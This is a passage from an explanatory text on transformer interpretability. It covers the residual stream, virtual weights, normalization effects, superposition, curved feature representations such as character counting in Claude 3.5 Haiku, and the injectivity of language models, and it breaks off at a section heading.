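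The method doesn't explain why the settings took the values they did. If we replaced the embedding of "France" with that of "Italy" but kept the matrices recorded for France, we would have no reason to expect "Rome", since the real model would also change its attention proportions and dimmer factors. Golden says that the map is accurate only at the exact input where it was computed, and that even a short distance away the right matrices are very different. Researchers therefore have to recompute them for every prompt. (The Jacobian lens, which a later section covers, instead averages ordinary Jacobians over many prompts.)

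### Does the computation sit in the nonlinear steps?

The nonlinear steps are necessary, but in the exclusive-or network the first matrix also does some of the computing. It adds x₁ and x₂, and it discards the difference between "good" and "not bad". ReLU never combines x₁ with x₂, because it acts on each entry separately.

The final weights matter just as much. If we keep both ReLUs and change the last line to y = h₂, the network computes "and", which is 1 only for the input (1, 1). With y = h₁ − h₂ it computes "or", which is 1 for every input except (0, 0). All three networks use the same nonlinear functions, and each input turns on the same units in all three, so the nonlinear step alone can't explain which function the network computes.

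A more direct test is to replace an MLP block in a language model with a single matrix, which removes the block's nonlinear step. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports that this often does little damage, which suggests that the nonlinear steps don't do all the important work. The paper tested each layer of GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, using the matrix that best reproduced the MLP block's outputs. In 70% of the layers, the replacement raised the model's perplexity by less than 3%. Perplexity is e raised to the average prediction error, so a 3% increase adds about 0.03 to that error.

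The paper also describes a gate trained to send each activation through either the full block or its linear replacement. The gate could send 40% of the individual computations through the linear replacement with no measurable loss. In one layer, perplexity improved by 0.06%.

These results weaken the claim that an MLP block contributes mainly through its nonlinear function, but they don't show that the model can do without that function. Perplexity averages over all tokens, most of which may be easy to predict, so a block could be very important for a few rare facts and hardly affect the average. Replacing one block also leaves the nonlinear steps in the attention heads and other blocks in place, and small losses might add up if we replaced many blocks.

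It is also hard to predict which blocks a matrix can replace. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) measured how much of each block's output the best linear map could reproduce in three small twelve-layer models. The share varied irregularly from layer to layer, and the pattern was very different in GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, which are similar in size and use the same nonlinear function. The paper concludes that how linear a block is depends on training, not architecture.

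## The residual stream: a running sum that layers read and write

Attention heads and MLP blocks do most of a transformer's computing, and they pass on their results by adding them to the residual stream. At each token position, a layer makes two additions:

- h′ = h + Attention(h)
- h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the vector that reaches the layer and h″ is the vector the next layer receives. Attention(h) also depends on the vectors at earlier positions. The equations leave out normalization, which affects what components read from the stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for building algorithms into a transformer's weights by hand, starts from the same two equations.

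Substituting each layer's equations into the next layer's shows that the vector at any depth is the embedding plus every output added so far. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. Apart from constant offsets, its final vector at each position is exactly the sum of 158 vectors: a token embedding, a position vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

In the small ReLU networks of the earlier sections, each layer replaced the vector with its own output, so information reached a later layer only if every layer in between preserved it. In a transformer, whatever a component adds stays in the stream until another component changes it, so layer 40 can read what layer 2 wrote. This is why Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel between layers.

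### A write, a read and an erasure

Suppose a residual stream has four dimensions and the vector at one position starts as (1, 0, 0, 0). A head copies something from an earlier position and adds (0, 2, 0, 0). An MLP block with a single hidden unit then computes ReLU(second coordinate − 1), multiplies (0, −2, 1, 0) by the result, and adds the product to the stream.

| Step | Added to the stream | Stream afterwards |
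|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Head writes | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0, 0) |
| Unit reads 2, computes ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 and writes | (0, −2, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |

The unit has put its result in the third coordinate and erased the head's output from the second. A later component that reads only the second coordinate gets 0, just as it would if the head had written nothing. A 1 in the third coordinate still implies that the second was 2, but only components that read the third coordinate can use that information. The unrolled sum still includes the head's (0, 2, 0, 0) and the −2 that cancels it, so it lists what each component wrote, though much of that may no longer be in the stream.

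This unit erases the second coordinate completely only if the head wrote exactly 2. If the head had written 3, the unit would have computed 2 and left (1, −1, 2, 0). Two units can erase any value s. One computes ReLU(s) and subtracts it, and the other computes ReLU(−s) and adds it, so together they add −s. Yang and colleagues give a general version, in which an MLP block adds f(x) − x to the stream and so replaces x with f(x). An MLP block typically has four units per dimension, so cancelling every coordinate with the two-unit method would take half of them.

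It is less clear how often trained models erase information. Elhage and colleagues reported hints of erasure in 2021. Some MLP units had nearly opposite reading and writing directions, as in the example, where the cosine of the angle between them is −0.89. Some heads also attended mainly to their own position and appeared to write the negative of what they read there. Elhage and colleagues noted that such components might delete information only in certain cases.

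### Virtual weights

Because each component only adds to the stream, we can work out from the weights how strongly one component's output feeds another's input. Let W_out be the second matrix of an early MLP block and W_in the first matrix of a later one. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of the product W_in·W_out virtual weights. Each one is the dot product of the direction an early unit writes along and the direction a later unit reads along. In the example, the head wrote (0, 2, 0, 0) and the unit reads along (0, 1, 0, 0), so the product is 2. If the head had written (0, 0, 0, 2), the product would be 0 and the unit would not have responded. The number of layers in between doesn't change the product. A later head has three such connections to an earlier component, through its queries, its keys and its values.

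Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computed these connections for whole models, including about 620 million pairs of MLP units in GPT-2 small. Wang divided each connection by the sizes of the two matrices, which for a pair of units gives the absolute value of the cosine between their directions. This value was at least 0.2 for 140,927 pairs, whereas random directions would produce about 14 such pairs. On ordinary text, the activity of the most closely aligned pairs had a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

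The heads are even further from random. In the seven models that Wang mapped, 70% to 89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance. Some pairs were unusually well aligned. Others were closer to perpendicular than expected by chance, which limits how much one head affects the other. In two models with public training records, the aligned pairs appeared within the first thousand training steps and the near-perpendicular pairs developed later. Among the strongest connections between heads in GPT-2 small, the median distance was five layers, so heads use the stream to skip the layers in between.

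A virtual weight shows that one component could affect another, but the first may never be active when the second would respond. To check whether the connections matter, Wang tested 30 heads that an algorithm had grouped from the connections alone. He replaced their outputs with averages while GPT-2 small processed a random sequence twice. Normally the model predicts the second copy much better because it can copy from the first. The replacement removed 94.7% of that improvement, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups with the same number of heads in each layer.

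### Axes that should not matter

Rotating the stream, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, doesn't change what a model computes, because the virtual weights stay the same. Under a rotation R, each virtual weight becomes W_in·R⁻¹·R·W_out, which equals W_in·W_out. In the example, a rotation could turn the head's output into (0, 1.41, 1.41, 0) and the unit's reading direction into (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0). Their dot product would still be 2, although the second coordinate would no longer mean anything by itself.

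Some coordinates are nevertheless special in trained models. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, large features should be spread over many coordinates.

The model doesn't seem to need these special axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah used a form of normalization that treats all directions alike, then randomly rotated the trained model, and its prediction error of about 3.02 hardly changed. They also trained models with a different random rotation at every read and write, and these performed as well as the original. The special axes therefore appear to be a side effect of training. They thought the most likely cause was the optimizer, Adam, but had not proved it. Adam scales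 each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. The follow-up *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that rotating the weights before training and rotating them back afterwards gives the same model with plain gradient descent but a different one with Adam.

The rotation argument is correct about what a transformer can compute, but it doesn't predict what the transformer's activations look like. A researcher who finds an extreme value in one coordinate can't assume either that the coordinate represents a feature or that it is arbitrary.

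### Sixty writers for every dimension

A transformer's components have far more outputs than the stream has dimensions. GPT-2 small has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 MLP units, and its 144 heads have 64 output dimensions each, or 9,216 in total. These 46,080 outputs share a stream of 768 dimensions, or 60 outputs per dimension. At most 768 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so most components have to write along directions that overlap with those of others. Erasing old information would reduce the resulting interference, and so would using very few directions for each connection. The next section covers how many features can share a vector in this way.

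Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found connections of the second kind in GPT-2 small. They used prompts such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that some heads detect that "John" appears twice, and later "inhibition heads" use that signal to stop a "mover head" from attending to "John", so the mover head copies "Mary" instead.

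Virtual weights between whole heads were too noisy to show these connections, so Merullo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 rank-one parts. In each inhibition head, one or two parts accounted for most of the connection to the mover head. Deleting the most strongly connected part usually reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%. The connection from a repeated-name head to the inhibition heads ran through two dimensions, but the researchers didn't find a similarly narrow channel for a connection through a head's keys.

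The one-dimensional channels carry a position in the list of names. Moving the activation one way along a channel makes the mover head avoid the first name, and moving it the other way makes the head avoid the second, regardless of what the names are.

Merullo and colleagues then gave the model a list of objects, followed by a shuffled list with one object missing, and asked it to name that object. Three channels formed a three-dimensional space with a region for each place in the list. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up. When the researchers set the activation to the region for the correct answer, accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieved with four. The model's difficulty with long lists therefore came partly from crowding in this small space, even though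 the stream has hundreds of other dimensions.

These experiments depended on a mechanism that others had already traced in a small model. Wang's map didn't start from a known mechanism and also covers larger models, but its results complicate the idea of separate, narrow channels. Wang used the map to choose two directions that many heads share. Deleting them from the 4,096-dimensional stream of Pythia-6.9B removed 89.5% of the model's improvement on repeated sequences, while deleting two random directions removed 0.2%.

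However, the first deletion also raised the model's prediction error on ordinary text by 8.6. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give an error of only about 10.8, so the model had lost most of its ability to predict text. These two directions are evidently important for copying, but the model does not use them only for that.

### Normalization makes every write affect every read

Each component reads a normalized copy of the stream, so writes along unrelated directions can interfere. In the example, the stream is (1, 2, 0, 0) when the MLP unit reads it. If the block first normalizes this vector as described earlier, the second coordinate becomes 1.79 and the unit computes ReLU(1.79 − 1) = 0.79. If a second head also adds (0, 0, 4, 0), which is perpendicular to the unit's reading direction, the vector is longer and normalization divides it by a larger number. The second coordinate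 then becomes only 0.87, and the unit computes ReLU(0.87 − 1) = 0. The second head has turned the unit off even though the virtual weight between them is zero.

Golden treated the divisors as constants. This makes the sum of contributions exact again for a single run, but the divisors would be wrong if one contribution changed.

The essay *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes the broader objection that adding a vector v to the stream in the middle of a model doesn't simply change the final vector by v, because every later component may respond differently. This happens even in the original example, which has no normalization. Adding (0, 1, 0, 0) just before the MLP unit changes the final vector from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (1, −1, 2, 0), a difference of (0, −1, 1, 0).

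The essay also points out that we can write any network's current activation as a weighted sum of all its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 for the latest layer and 0 for the others, so having such a sum doesn't make a transformer special. This is right about linearity, but a transformer gives every earlier output a weight of 1, so later components can still read those outputs directly. The essay accepts that the additions are interesting and may help explain why adding vectors to the stream often works as an intervention, but argues that each such method needs its own experimental support because the architecture alone doesn't guarantee it will work.

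### Growing vectors and fading layers

The stream's vectors also tend to get longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason. If every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the squared lengths add on average, so the sum has a length of about √L after L layers. After 100 layers the length is about 10, and another vector of length 1 turns the sum by only about 6 degrees. Since components read a normalized copy, the new vector affects their input only through this small change of direction. It would need a length of about 10 to have a large effect.

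Later layers add to a longer vector, so their outputs count for less unless those outputs grow too. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the length of the residual stream vectors increases by about 4.5% per layer over most of the model, or roughly fivefold from layer 5 to layer 41. The outputs of the heads and MLP blocks grow at about the same rate, so the early outputs shrink relative to the total. This growth may be a substitute for erasing old vectors, because cancelling one exactly requires its length, which normalization removes, while adding a larger new vector doesn't.

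Other evidence suggests that later layers often contribute less. Sun and colleagues (2025) called this the curse of depth and, according to *IMU-1* (2026), traced it to the accumulated effects of normalization. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared models of the same width but different depths. In the deeper models, the final activations varied more, and individual layers were less useful and more redundant.

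Sun and colleagues proposed dividing the normalized vector in layer l by √l, which slows the stream's growth. It's uncertain whether this makes the later layers more useful. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that interventions on later layers had smaller effects in models with this scaling than in ordinary ones, and concluded that the scaling moves computation into earlier layers.

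At extreme depths, adding layers can make a model worse. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes another remedy, trained models with up to 512 layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3. Models with the usual arrangement, which normalizes only the copy that a component reads, stopped improving after 256 layers and were worse at 512, although the 512-layer result comes from a single training run. That test used the same maximum learning rate for every design. When the researchers tuned the rate for each design, the three they reported as still breaking down with depth did not include the usual arrangement, so some of its decline may have come from the learning rate.

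### Wider streams

Some recent designs change the stream itself. Hyper-connections, which date from 2024, replace the single vector at each position with n parallel vectors of the same length. If X is the table with these vectors as its rows, a block F updates it as follows:

X′ = A·X + bᵀ·F(c·X)

The row of weights c combines the n vectors into the block's single input. The row b determines how much of the block's output goes to each vector, and the n-by-n matrix A mixes the vectors with one another. With n = 1 and all three weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary update, h + F(h).

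The mixing matrix A can make training unstable because its effects multiply from layer to layer. If A lengthened the vectors by 5% each time, they would be almost 19 times as long after 60 applications. If it shortened them by 5%, they would shrink to less than a twentieth of their original length. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, addressed this in *mHC* (2025), short for manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which requires the entries of A to be nonnegative and every row and column to sum to 1. As *mHC-SSM* (2026) explains, such matrices never lengthen a vector, and their products have the same properties. Because each column sums to 1, mixing also leaves the sum of the n vectors unchanged, much as the ordinary stream carries its vector forward unchanged.

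Under this constraint, repeated mixing can also make the vectors nearly the same. Suppose n = 2 and A = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]], so each step replaces each vector with 90% of itself plus 10% of the other. After ten steps, apart from what the blocks have added, each vector is about 55% of its original value plus 45% of the other's, so the two are nearly the same. To keep different information in different vectors, a model has to learn matrices that mix them very little or only swap them.

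*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has since used the constrained version in a full model series. *mHC* says the original hyper-connections improved performance substantially but also caused severe training instability and extra memory traffic. The gains from a wider stream could mean that the ordinary stream was too narrow, though *mHC-lite* (2026) says only that a single stream is "potentially limiting" for very deep networks.

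The crowding in GPT-2 small makes a bottleneck plausible, but a performance gain from hyper-connections doesn't establish one by itself. Hyper-connections add storage, but they also let the model learn how strongly each block reads, writes and carries information forward. Learning how strongly to carry information could help with fading layers even if the stream had plenty of room. Each block still reads a single vector of the original length, so the extra storage wouldn't help if the bottleneck were how much a block can read at once.

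We would learn more by examining what the parallel vectors contain. According to *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), researchers have only begun to study how trained models use them. We would have much better evidence that a single stream is too narrow if the vectors held different information and merging them damaged the model more than removing the learned connection strengths did.

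## How one vector holds many features at once

At each token position, a transformer has a single vector for everything it has worked out there, such as the language of the text, its topic and the grammar of the current sentence. The most common account of how all this fits into one list of numbers is the linear representation hypothesis. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the term became popular in machine learning through *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). On this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and a feature's strength is the length of the activation along that direction. If the strengths are f₁, f₂, … and the directions are the unit vectors w₁, w₂, …, the activation is

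h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

If the directions are perpendicular, the dot product of h with w₁ is exactly f₁. The next layer begins by taking dot products, so it can read each feature in one step. This is a large part of why Elhage and colleagues expected networks to store features this way. The hypothesis covers only how features combine into a vector. Features can depend on the input in much more complicated ways. For example, whether a text is sarcastic is surely not a linear function of its embeddings.

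*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong one, in which all or nearly all are. The meaning of a feature's strength depends on the feature. Some features, such as the formality of a text, come in degrees, while others, such as whether a name refers to Marie Curie, are either present or absent. For the second kind, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that the length reflects how much evidence the input provides for the feature, or how relevant the feature is to the next token.

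### Two meanings of "distributed"

People who call a representation distributed may mean that a feature affects many coordinates, or that it has no single direction. The first can be true without the second. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we rotate everything by 45 degrees. Both features now affect both coordinates, but each still has a single direction, because a rotation leaves dot products unchanged, as it did in the residual stream.

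*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rotation like this to explain why polysemantic neurons are weak evidence that features overlap. A neuron is a single unit of a layer, and it is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. The rotated example has two polysemantic neurons, although its features don't overlap.

A feature can also lack a direction when the vector has very few coordinates. In the exclusive-or example, "positive" has no direction in the space of the two inputs, but it has one in the hidden layer.

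Whether a feature has a direction can depend on how researchers describe it. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) recounts how researchers tried to read the board state from a model trained on the game Othello. A linear probe was enough once they labeled pieces as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. Black and white alternate turns, so a piece's color is an exclusive-or of its owner and the turn.

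### Superposition and its cost

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition is the use of such directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. Its cost is interference. When a later unit takes the dot product of h with wᵢ, it gets

h·wᵢ = fᵢ + (the sum over every other feature j of fⱼ times the cosine between wⱼ and wᵢ)

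For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosine averages 1/4,096, so a typical cosine is about 1/64. The contributions of different features are as often negative as positive and partly cancel. If k other features are active with strength 1, the noise is therefore about √k/64. Suppose the model stores 100,000 features and a later layer treats a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5:

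| Active features | Typical noise | Absent features that appear present |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | almost never any |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 70 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | about 15,000 |

The noise in each reading depends on how many features are active and barely on how many the model stores. The code works because most features are absent from most inputs. For example, few tokens have anything to do with Marie Curie or Othello.

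Choosing the directions carefully instead of at random would barely reduce the total interference. A lower bound from Shi and colleagues implies that the squared cosines among d unit vectors in m dimensions average at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)). For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine is therefore at least 0.0153, compared with 0.0156 for random directions. Training can still affect which features overlap most, and it helps if those features rarely occur together.

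The table describes typical combinations of features. In an unlucky combination, all the overlaps have the same sign and the noise is about k/64, which is 0.39 for 25 features. Guaranteeing low noise for every combination therefore requires a width that grows roughly as k². Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that no single matrix can do much better. Methods that search for the smallest set of features consistent with h need a width that grows roughly in proportion to k, but one matrix multiplication can't do this search.

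ReLU can help recover features with less computation. Suppose two features, each either 0 or 1, share one dimension in opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. Then ReLU(h) gives f₁ and ReLU(−h) gives f₂, except when both features are active and cancel out. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, both are active on one input in 10,000. The best linear readout explains at most half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that a nonlinear step would recover almost perfectly.

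### The toy models of 2022

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. Their networks had to compress n features into m dimensions and then recover them:

- h = Wx
- x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature in x was 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training minimized the squared error, with more weight on some features than on others. The columns of W are the feature directions, so the researchers could inspect them directly.

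With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often each feature was absent. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU stored only as many features as it had dimensions, no matter how sparse they were.

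The ReLU erases negative interference. If only one feature is active, a feature in the opposite direction gets a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero. A slightly negative offset b also removes small positive interference, but it shrinks the true signal. Without these corrections, the benefit of representing an extra feature never exceeds the harm from the interference it adds.

With two features and one dimension, the best solution switched abruptly from dropping the less important feature to storing both in opposite directions. In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed separate groups with regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured each feature's share of a dimension, which for unit vectors is 1 divided by the sum of its squared cosines with all the features, itself included. This share is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 for an opposite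 pair and 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3 for a triangle. Features in pentagons had a share of 2/5 each, and those in tetrahedra had 3/4.

They suspected that this tidy geometry was at least partly peculiar to the toy model. Superposition is also harder to establish in language models, because nobody knows their features in advance. A common method, the sparse autoencoder, learns a large set of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. Many of these directions look meaningful, but Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several tests.

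If interference between nearly perpendicular directions limits a model, its prediction error should fall roughly in proportion to 1/m as its width m grows, because the average squared cosine between those directions is 1/m. In a 2025 comparison of open-weight language models, error fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted 1/m. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, since other mechanisms could produce similar scaling.

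### Computing with features that share dimensions

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that must compute, for every pair of features, whether both are present. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs. The obvious method uses one unit per pair, and each unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), as the second unit of the exclusive-or network did.

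Their construction shares the units instead:

1. Connect each unit to a random subset of the features with weight 1, and give it an offset of −1. The unit is then on when at least two features in its subset are present.
2. To find out whether features a and b are both present, average all the units connected to both.
3. If both are present, every one of these units is on. If only a is present, a unit is on only if its subset also happens to include another active feature, which is rare when few features are active.

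If the input features are themselves in superposition, the number of units grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, apart from logarithmic factors. But those factors are enormous. Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factor is about 25 billion for a million features, even in the easier case where each input has its own coordinate. The theorem is therefore evidence that such sharing is possible, but it doesn't provide an estimate for any real layer.

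Small errors would also grow from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that push each feature's reading back towards 0 or 1. They mention weak evidence for something similar in GPT-2 small, whose output hardly changes when researchers shift an activation slightly.

A network can store far more features than it can compute. Adler and Shavit (2024) reached this conclusion with a counting argument in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Suppose a network must be able to compute d′ pair outputs in any order, with its weights determining which order. There are d′! orderings, so the weights need about d′·log d′ bits to specify one. A network with a fixed number of m-by-m matrices and a fixed precision has only about m² bits, which limits d′ to roughly m²/log m. By contrast, the number of sparse features that m dimensions can store grows exponentially with m.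 *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) notes that Adler and Shavit's construction gets close to their limit by applying a threshold after every stage.

None of this shows that training finds such solutions. A 2025 experiment seemed to show that it does, using a network of 50 units that had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Its error was lower than that of a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others. But a follow-up found that this advantage came from an unintended linear mixture of the features in the target, and disappeared without it. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) then trained a network on a version of the task without the mixture. With squared error, the network learned half of the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily,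 it learned all 100 about equally well. Each feature used five to seven units, and each unit served ten to twelve features.

Training can therefore find shared computation in a small network, if the objective favors it. Claims about larger networks also need to specify what counts as success. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) warns that a layer can have a tiny average error and still fail on most inputs. In the example with 499,500 pairs, one wrong answer per input would be an error rate of 0.0002%, yet the layer would never get a whole input right.

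### Features on curves

Some features seem to need more than one direction. For example, some models arrange the days of the week or the months of the year in a circle. But *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that such circles can result from compressing ordinary one-dimensional features. Stronger evidence would be a curve whose shape the model uses in a calculation.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict where each line ends. Suppose the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten more, including the space before it and the full stop after it. The model should predict a line break. Tokens don't come with character counts, so the model has to add up the lengths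 of the tokens in the line, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

The average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe after the second layer can still explain 98.5% of the variance in the count using a single direction, because the curve advances along that direction.

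The curve is a compromise between placing the counts along a straight line and giving each count its own perpendicular direction. On a straight line with equal steps, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and normalization removes most differences in length. Separate perpendicular directions would use up 150 dimensions. On the curve, all the vectors have similar lengths and only neighboring counts are close together.

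Several attention heads build the curve together. In the first layer, the output of each of these heads lies nearly on a straight line, but the sum of their outputs is curved. Heads in the second layer then refine the estimate.

### How attention compares two curves

The model represents the line width on a second curve, at the tokens that end earlier lines. An attention head compares this width with the count. In a simplified two-dimensional version, we can put a count of i at an angle of 2i degrees on a unit circle, and a width of k at 2k degrees. If the head's query matrix turns the count by 10 degrees and its key matrix leaves the width unchanged, the dot product of the resulting query and key is the cosine of 2(k − i) − 10 degrees. This is largest when k − i = 5, so the head attends most strongly to the earlier line break when five characters remain, whatever the line width.

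This effect couldn't arise if the count i and the width k were represented on straight lines, because their dot product would be proportional to i·k. That product is 2,100 both for a count of 42 and a width of 50, which leaves 8 characters, and for a count of 30 and a width of 70, which leaves 40.

The real head does much the same as the simplified one. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and they match best when the two numbers are equal. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the cosine similarity reaches almost 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width.

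A single head can't distinguish every number of remaining characters. In the simplified version, it gives the same score with 2 characters left as with 8, because both are 3 away from its peak. Gurnee and colleagues found that one of the real heads couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Other heads turn the curve by different amounts, and their combined output distinguishes all the relevant values. Near the end of the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate most cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

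Interventions support this account. Deleting the subspace with the character count from an early layer greatly increased the prediction error at line breaks and had little effect elsewhere. Replacing only the part of the activation in the six dimensions with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. (Whether this count also enters the J-space, which a later section covers, is a separate question.)

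How much the curve counts against the linear representation hypothesis depends on what we call a feature. Gurnee and colleagues could also describe the curve with ten features from a learned dictionary, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Each feature has a direction, and two or three together reconstruct the position on the curve. "About 45 characters" can therefore be a linear feature even though "number of characters" is not, since doubling the vector for 40 doesn't produce the vector for 80. The linear description is accurate, but it describes one rotation as many interactions between separate features.

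### What counts as a feature's location

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count as a curve in a six-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, in particular layers and at particular token positions. The count therefore has a fairly definite location, but someone who searched for a character-counting neuron might find nothing convincing and conclude that the count is everywhere. A feature that follows the linear representation hypothesis lies along a single direction, which may involve every coordinate.

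In a model with superposition, deleting one feature's direction also removes part of every other feature that overlaps with it, so a change in the output doesn't prove that the feature being tested caused it. Gurnee and colleagues raise this problem for their own deletion experiment, but consider it less serious there because the character count is active at nearly every token, so other features that shared its dimensions would often interfere with it.

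## Information that is present and information that can be used

By the standard mathematical definition of information, a model's activations as a whole can't gain information from one layer to a later one, though the activations at a single token position can. This holds even when a probe can read a feature in layer 20 but not in layer 2.

The definition starts from entropy. The entropy H(Y) of an unknown Y is the average number of bits, or yes-no answers, that we need to identify it. If Y is one of 64 equally likely countries, its entropy is log₂ 64 = 6 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average number of bits that someone who already knows X still needs. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

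I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The data-processing inequality states that no computation on X can increase its information about Y. For any function t,

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

In a set of 64 prompts of the form "The capital of France is", each naming a different country, the five embeddings together contain 6 bits about the country. Each layer computes the next five vectors from the current five and the fixed weights, so the five vectors at any layer together contain at most 6 bits about the country.

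The vector at "is" starts with 0 bits about the country. This amount can increase without violating the inequality, because the next vector at "is" depends on all five positions. A single head that attends to the country's name can raise it to 6 bits. MLP blocks don't combine information across positions, so only an attention block can increase the information a position's vector contains about the prompt.

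Information about the prompt can therefore accumulate at one position over the layers, but it does not accumulate in the activations as a whole.

### Different prompts give different vectors

The inequality allows information to disappear, and several steps in a transformer look likely to lose some. Normalization sends (3, 4) and (6, 8) to the same vector, and a head's value matrix erases thousands of directions. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that such components are not injective, meaning they can send two different inputs to the same output. But a language model receives only sequences of tokens, and it could keep all of these distinct even if it would merge other inputs.

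Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this is what almost always happens. With probability 1, any two different prompts give different final vectors at the last position. The vector at "is" would then identify the entire prompt. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
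- Every component is real-analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes it near every point. Swish qualifies, but ReLU doesn't because of its corner at zero.
- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof uses the squared distance between two different prompts' final vectors, which is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. This one isn't zero everywhere, because we can choose weights by hand that make a head attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. Random weights therefore have zero probability of making the two vectors coincide. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the same is true of all pairs at once.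 A gradient descent step almost never collapses a region of weights with volume into one without, so the result still holds after training.

The result has exceptions, such as a model with identical embeddings for two tokens, but someone would have to build them deliberately. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extended the theorem to every layer and noted that it doesn't cover common practices such as clipping gradients and training in low precision. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the model's output, where different prompts almost surely give at least slightly different next-token probabilities.

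Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions, or pairs of prompts with the same vector. They compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any layer of the models they tested. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, which gave about 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B. They again found no collisions. The closest pairs were nearly identical pieces of code that differed in details such as blank lines at the end.

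In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' vectors rose from 0.001 in the first layer to 0.62 in the last. The vectors also get longer with depth, which can increase the distance between them without separating the prompts any better. When von Strauss corrected for length in Llama 3 and Qwen models, the separation stayed roughly constant across layers.

### Recovering the prompt

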